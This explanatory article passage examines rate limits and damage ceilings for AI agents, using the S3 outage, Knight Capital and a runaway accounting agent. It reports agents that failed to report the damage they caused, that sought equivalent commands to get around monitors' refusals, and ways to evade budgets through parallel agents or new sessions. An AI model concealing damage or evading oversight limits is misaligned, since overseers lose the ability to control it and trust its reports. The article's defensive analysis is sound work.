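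Both systems had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which Amazon hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. S3 began to serve files again at 12:26 pm and was back to normal at 1:54 pm, four hours and 17 minutes after the command. The outage disrupted many other companies' products, including Slack and Trello, as King (2017) reports in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*.

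Amazon then made the tool remove servers more slowly and added a check that blocks any removal that would leave a part of S3 below the minimum capacity it needs.

Amazon hasn't published the number of servers, so these figures are invented. Suppose the index ran on 100 servers and needed at least 70, and the command removed 50 at once. If the tool had removed one server a minute, the index would have kept working for 30 minutes. In that time, the employee could have seen the wrong servers disappearing and stopped the command before it affected customers. If nobody had noticed, the same outage would have begun half an hour later.

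The minimum would have prevented the outage even if nobody had been watching, because the tool would have refused to leave the index with fewer than 70 servers, regardless of which servers the employee had meant to remove. The check had to cover every part of S3, as it does, because a minimum only for the system named in the command would not have protected the index.

Slower removal is a drawback when staff urgently need to take faulty servers out of service. The minimum also has to be raised as demand grows, since a figure that was safe for a small service may be too low years later. Amazon also brought forward plans to divide the index into smaller sections called cells, which lowers *S* by limiting how much one failure can affect.

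The outage also disabled one of Amazon's warning systems. Until 11:37 am, staff couldn't update the status of individual services on the public status page, because the program they used to do it depended on S3. An alarm about an agent likewise shouldn't depend on a system the agent can damage.

### Both designs applied to customer records

In a hypothetical example, a firm has 10,000 customer records, and a manager asks an agent to correct the addresses of 40 named customers. The database lets the agent edit those 40 records immediately. Edits to any other record wait in a queue that releases one a minute. When 20 edits are waiting, the database blocks the agent, holds the waiting edits and alerts the staff. It also rejects any deletion that would leave fewer than 9,900 records.

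The agent misreads the request and starts changing addresses throughout the database. The speeds come from earlier examples, except for that of an attacker who deliberately makes one change a minute through a hijacked agent.

| Agent | Time until the database blocks it | Other records changed by then | Other records changed in an hour without the throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, 50 edits a second | 0.4 seconds | 0 | 9,960 |
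| API agent, one edit every 2.5 seconds | 50 seconds | 0 | 1,440 |
| Screen agent, one edit every 38 seconds | About 34 minutes | About 34 | 95 |
| Patient attacker, one edit a minute | Never | No limit | 60 |

With the throttle, the screen agent does more damage than the script because it takes longer to fill the queue. The patient attacker could change all the other records in just under seven days. If the attacker deleted records instead, the minimum would stop the deletions after 100 minutes and 100 records.

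Ordinary database permissions often don't provide such a minimum. Kaya and colleagues tested the restricted accounts that database vendors recommend for applications and found that they generally prevented agents from deleting a whole table but still let them delete the records in it. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the restrictions hardly reduced the loss of original records. A minimum number of records would limit these deletions, but it wouldn't protect against overwriting, because 10,000 records with blank addresses still count as 10,000.

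Like any rate limit, the queue has to count records instead of requests, or a batch call would take up only one place.

The database also has to reply immediately that an edit is pending. The worms kept making new attempts while earlier ones waited, but many agents make one call and wait for the reply. If the reply came only after the edit had gone through, the queue would never hold more than one edit from such an agent. The agent would still be limited to one record a minute, but the alarm would never go off.

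The hardest part is deciding which records the task covers. If the agent draws up the list, any misunderstanding of the task will carry over to it. *RATION* (2026) instead uses a language model to turn the user's request into limits, such as which values a command may use and how much it may do in one call or in total. The model's instructions forbid adding restrictions that the request doesn't state. A request to "fix the wrong addresses" names no records, so the model would have no basis for a list. A request to update all 10,000 customers would put every record on the list, so the queue would hold back none of the updates.

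### Tests on AI agents

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a throttle like HP's on a live AI agent. Such a throttle would let usual actions through, queue unusual ones and raise an alarm when the queue grew too long. Kaya and colleagues compared permissions, lists of forbidden commands and backups, but not limits on speed. Other researchers have tested or proposed individual parts of the design.

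*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) reports 14 checks, including rate limiting, on a program that screens agents' commands. The program passed 13 and failed the other because it blocked a file deletion outright instead of asking the user. A script sent the commands, so the result shows that the limit works as programmed but not how an agent reacts to it.

Like HP's throttle, *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) limits only what is new, in this case the number of distinct facts an agent can read during a task. Repeating a query uses none of this allowance, and splitting a query into pages doesn't get the agent more facts. The allowance is a total, so a slow agent can't get around it by waiting. In tests, FactGate counted correctly for every scripted way of splitting a query, but it accepted only 55 percent of 40 new database queries written by language models. A query through it also cost 22 to 144 times as much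 as a direct one.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes an alarm intended to stop attackers from running up an agent's bill. At its strictest setting, it goes off when the text sent to the model grows by more than 5,000 tokens from one turn to the next. The alarm can reveal a runaway conversation, but it could miss an agent deleting a database, because the command to do that can be very short.

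Agents also need an external alarm because they often don't report the damage they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed or leaked files. In 68 percent of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, agents left no usable account of the damage in at least 20 percent of the trials in which they caused it, mostly because they ran out of turns first.

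*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) offers a little evidence on how limits affect useful work. It limited an agent that answers questions about factory data to three rounds of commands per question. The average number of commands fell from 11 to 4. On 24 questions with known answers, none of the agent's answers changed factually, though three gave less detail or different detail, such as weekly figures instead of daily ones. These tasks involved only reading, and agents that edit records may depend more on their extra steps.

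An agent that reaches a limit may also look for another command with the same effect. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that keeps a record of what it has refused and checks whether later requests would do the same thing to the same target. In tests on five agents, the full system reduced the success rate of attacks from 33.5–49.7 percent to 9–15 percent. The system also reviews add-ons before an agent uses them, so the result doesn't show how much the record of refusals contributed.

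Another gap is that limits on single agents don't cap their combined rate. HP's throttle kept a separate queue for each network address, so 100 infected machines could together contact 100 new machines a second without filling any queue. Similarly, 100 agents could each change one customer record a minute and finish all 10,000 in 100 minutes. A shared queue would catch them after about 12 seconds, but it could also block other agents' legitimate work when one agent misbehaves. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists coordinating budgets and throttling across agents as an open problem.

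## Ceilings on the total an automated system may do

A ceiling halts an automated system when its total reaches a set amount, while a rate limit lets damage keep growing until someone notices. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because one of its programs no longer had the counter that would have stopped it.

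### Old code on one of eight servers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router, a program called SMARS, received *parent orders* and split each into smaller *child orders*, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. One of its old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

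In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second.

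Before the market opened, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff noticed unusual positions building up as soon as trading began, but they couldn't tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

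When the orders stopped, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of other shares, which it had sold without owning. Stopping the router didn't reverse these trades, and Knight lost the $460 million on them.

### What the market access rule required

The SEC's market access rule had applied to brokers since July 2011. It required automatic controls that checked each order before it went out and blocked it if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset ceiling on credit or capital. The controls also had to block orders that looked wrong in price or size, or like duplicates.

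Knight had several controls, but none of them could stop the router.

| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The 212 parent orders were correct, and the fault came later |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't apply to these orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders still waiting to trade, and no automatic limit covered the whole firm |
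| $2 million limit on the account where unmatched trades collected | Knight hadn't connected it to the program that sent orders |
| Risk monitor | It showed trades only afterwards, raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

The $2 million limit came closest to working. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in total, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If Knight had connected the limit to the router, the orders would have stopped within about a second. Even a limit of $200 million would have stopped them in under a minute and a half. A cap on the size of each order wouldn't have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. (At Citigroup, 291 of the 349 mistaken orders got past a cap on individual orders in the same way.)

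Knight already used automatic ceilings elsewhere, in a trading group where some strategies shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The SEC also suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it, which would give each parent order its own ceiling. If a customer asked for 500 shares, the router couldn't buy more than 500. Power Peg's counter once enforced this limit, but a separate program would be safer because a change to the router couldn't remove the check.

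Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. A ceiling for the whole firm would have covered both faults without anyone predicting either. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

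### An accounting agent's $50,000 hour

An agent can run up a large bill even if it works much more slowly than Knight's router did. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultants, describes an incident at an unnamed financial-services company in which no attacker was involved. The company had an agent that investigated discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to reformat the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the incident for the trade press, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in more detail.

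Spread over an hour, 15,000 calls is just over four a second, or 250 a minute. Many rate limits would allow this. Gmail, for example, lets an app read 300 messages a minute one at a time. Reflex's default limit of 60 calls a minute would have slowed the agent, but the same charges would still have built up over a longer time. The next table assumes that each call costs $3.33 and that nobody notices.

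| Time until someone notices | No limit | 60 calls a minute | $500 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $833 | $200 | $500 |
| 1 hour | $50,000 | $12,000 | $500 |
| 1 day | $1.2 million | $288,000 | $500 |
| 1 week | $8.4 million | $2 million | $500 |

Only the ceiling limits the loss when nobody notices, but it works well with the rate limit. Adding the rate limit increases the time the agent takes to spend the $500 from 36 seconds to two and a half minutes, so someone has a better chance of stopping it before it reaches the ceiling.

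A daily quota of $500 gives weaker protection, because it renews itself each morning. An unnoticed loop would cost $15,000 in a month.

Churchill argues that a spending alert would have come too late, and that the program has to check the ceiling before each paid call. The price of a call to an AI model depends on the length of the answer, so it isn't known in advance. The program can deduct the highest possible price from the remaining budget before the call and return the difference afterwards.

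Churchill also recommends a cap on the call rate and imagines it stopping the agent at about the 200th call. That would work only if the cap was below four calls a second and reaching it stopped the agent. A cap that only refused some calls might not have been enough, because this agent had tried again when a tool failed.

A spending ceiling wouldn't have protected the company's transactions during the first $500 of calls either, because the agent could write directly to the billing databases. Churchill suggests that such an agent should only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

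A company also needs a ceiling on its account with the AI provider, because a ceiling in its own agent program wouldn't stop thieves who take over its access and use their own programs. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that such thieves sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in a day.

### A budget of damage

Money is easy to count, but an agent can also harm data, so a single total has to cover very different kinds of harm. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes giving each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage an agent could do with it. The weight combines how many people or systems the damage would affect (40 percent), how hard it is to reverse (40 percent) and how sensitive the data is (20 percent). A customer's personal record scores 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 on these, so its weight is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.72. The paper's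 other examples are a calendar entry (0.14), a shared team document (0.40), an email to an outsider (0.78) and a production database (0.88).

Every request goes through a gateway that the model can't alter. The gateway holds the agent's allowance for the session and deducts each action's weight before the action runs. If too little is left, the action doesn't run. Besides damage, the gateway limits five other totals, including the number of irreversible actions and the computing cost.

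An agent can pass part of its work to a sub-agent, but it can't give the sub-agent a larger allowance than its own. The sub-agent's ceiling is by default 70 percent of its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against it. Suppose an agent with a ceiling of 2 edits one customer record, then hands work to a sub-agent, which hands some of it to another.

| | Ceiling | Already used | Left | What it can still touch |
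|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 2.00 | 0.72 | 1.28 | Any one of the five resources |
| Its sub-agent | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 | A team document or calendar entry |
| The sub-agent's sub-agent | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.26 | A calendar entry |

Muruaga proves a containment theorem for such chains: a parent could reach everything its sub-agent can. An agent can reach a resource if it has permission to use it and the resource's weight fits within the agent's remaining allowance. The proof works down the chain one step at a time. A sub-agent's permissions are never wider than its parent's, its ceiling is never higher, and it has always used at least as much. It therefore never has more allowance left than its parent, so any resource that fits within its allowance also fits within its parent's. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent gets only what remains at that point in the chain.

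The theorem assumes that the weights are the same for every agent in the chain and that the agents can't change them. It doesn't assume that the weights are correct. If someone gave the production database a weight of 0.01, the theorem would still hold, but every agent in the chain could use the database many times.

The evidence for the budget is thin. Muruaga ran 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, some of which tried to exceed a budget, and all of them ended as predicted. In another test, the gateway blocked the third of three money transfers because the budget allowed two. The system also cut the success rate of attacks meant to leak data from between 75 and 100 percent to zero on four sets of tasks, but mainly through a different part, which forbids combinations such as reading private data and then sending it outside. With the whole system in place, the share of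 legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could. Muruaga doesn't report how much of this drop was due to the ceilings.

### When the weights are wrong

The weights are partly guesses, and the paper's own examples show how they can be wrong. An agent that has to correct 40 customer records needs an allowance of 28.8. The same allowance would cover 32 operations on the production database, because the database's weight is only 1.2 times that of a single customer record. If the database holds 10,000 such records, a weight based on the number of records would be 10,000 times that of a single record.

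Muruaga has other safeguards for this case. The agent's permissions can exclude the database, and an action with an impact score above a threshold needs separate approval. But a firm could also improve the weights by counting the database as 10,000 records and dividing every weight by 10,000 to keep it between 0 and 1. The theorem would still hold, and an allowance for 40 records would no longer cover an operation on the whole database.

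A ceiling still limits damage when its weights are moderately wrong. If editing a record does twice as much harm as its weight suggests, the agent can do twice the intended damage before it halts, whereas without a ceiling it could spoil every record. Even a loose ceiling can prevent most of a large loss, as the $200 million limit at Knight would have done. Giving an action no weight at all is a more serious error, because the agent could then repeat it without limit.

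Where a natural unit exists, such as dollars or shares, a ceiling in that unit avoids most of the guesswork. The market access rule uses money, perhaps for this reason, since a run of bad trades uses up a broker's capital.

### Many agents, many accounts

Separate ceilings can still add up to a high total. A hundred agents with $500 each can spend $50,000, as much as the accounting agent did, and a firm can easily run that many sessions in parallel. Muruaga's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares each sub-agent only with the agents above it. In the example above, the main agent has 1.28 left. If it started ten sub-agents and the gateway counted each one's use separately, they would have 0.68 each, or 6.8 together.

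Starting a new session is another way around the limit, because each session gets a new damage budget. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read private data in one session and sent it out in another, and the gateway allowed both because it keeps no record between sessions.

The remedy is to count where the loss would occur. A bank account, a customer database or a firm's account with an AI provider can have one counter for everything that draws on it, however many agents and sessions are involved. The market access rule takes this approach by requiring a broker to add up its exposure across the whole firm. Knight had limits for some of its trading groups but no firm-wide total that could stop orders.

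A shared counter has to deduct each amount in the same step as it checks the balance. Suppose $10 is left and 100 agents check it at the same moment. Each sees enough for a $3.33 call, so together they spend $333. If the counter checks and deducts for one request at a time, it allows three calls and refuses the other 97.

One faulty agent could use up a shared spending allowance and halt all the others. A firm can reduce this risk by setting a ceiling for each agent as well as a shared one, for example $500 per agent and $5,000 for all of them. It would then take ten faulty agents to stop everyone's work.

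Shared counters work less well for a company that can't tell which accounts are being used together. Mandiant found attackers registering accounts automatically and pooling them to get around billing limits on commercial AI services. Mandiant suggests that AI providers look for signs of this in network traffic. A firm protecting its own database can count every change made to it, so it doesn't need to identify the attackers' accounts.

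### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself do damage. An agent that moves $1,000 between two accounts has to reduce one balance and then increase the other. If it reaches its ceiling after the first step, $1,000 is missing from the books. Checking each action separately, as Muruaga's gateway does, doesn't prevent this.

Databases can group changes that belong together into a *transaction*, so that either all of them take effect or none do. The counter can likewise reserve the allowance for the whole group before the first change. When work spans several services, a single transaction is often impossible, but the agent can reserve enough to finish the current item and halt before the next. An agent correcting 10,000 addresses under a ceiling of 100 would then leave 100 customers with complete new addresses and 9,900 with their old ones. The list would be unfinished,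 but every record on it would be usable, and the log would show where to resume.

A ceiling may also need an exception for cleanup. After a halt at Knight, the staff would still have had to sell the unwanted shares, so a ceiling on the firm's positions should allow orders that reduce them. But the exception shouldn't cover every attempted repair. When Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code, they started Power Peg on seven more servers. The ceiling would have limited what those servers did too.

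### Renewals that nobody reads

A ceiling limits the total loss only if the person who renews it reviews each request. Suppose the accounting agent has a ceiling of $500, and an employee approves every request for another $500 after one minute without reviewing it. The agent spends $500 in 36 seconds, waits 60 seconds and starts again. It would spend $18,750 an hour, compared with $50,000 without a ceiling. The ceiling then works only as a rate limit, so the total loss again depends on how soon someone notices.

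People do approve things this way, as Huang and Zhou observe, and they do it more when requests are frequent. A ceiling should therefore be high enough that ordinary jobs rarely reach it. If a typical investigation of the accounts costs $20, a ceiling of $500 leaves plenty of room, and a request for more is a sign that something is wrong. Muruaga sets similar targets for the separate approval of high-impact actions. Fewer than 15 percent of actions should need a person's approval, and fewer than 1 percent should go ahead without approval they needed.

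The request should also make the problem clear, for example "This agent has made 150 calls about one record and hasn't corrected it." An employee who sees only "Approve another $500?" won't know about the loop. The gateway should write the request from its own log, since the agent may not understand what has gone wrong.

In Muruaga's system, an approval covers one exact action, works once and expires. Permission to pay one supplier does not cover paying another. This is safer than a general renewal but produces more requests, so it suits a few dangerous actions better than 10,000 address changes. For routine work, a firm can cap the number of renewals. If an employee can renew the $500 limit twice and a manager must approve any further renewal, an employee who approves every request can let the agent spend at most $1,500.
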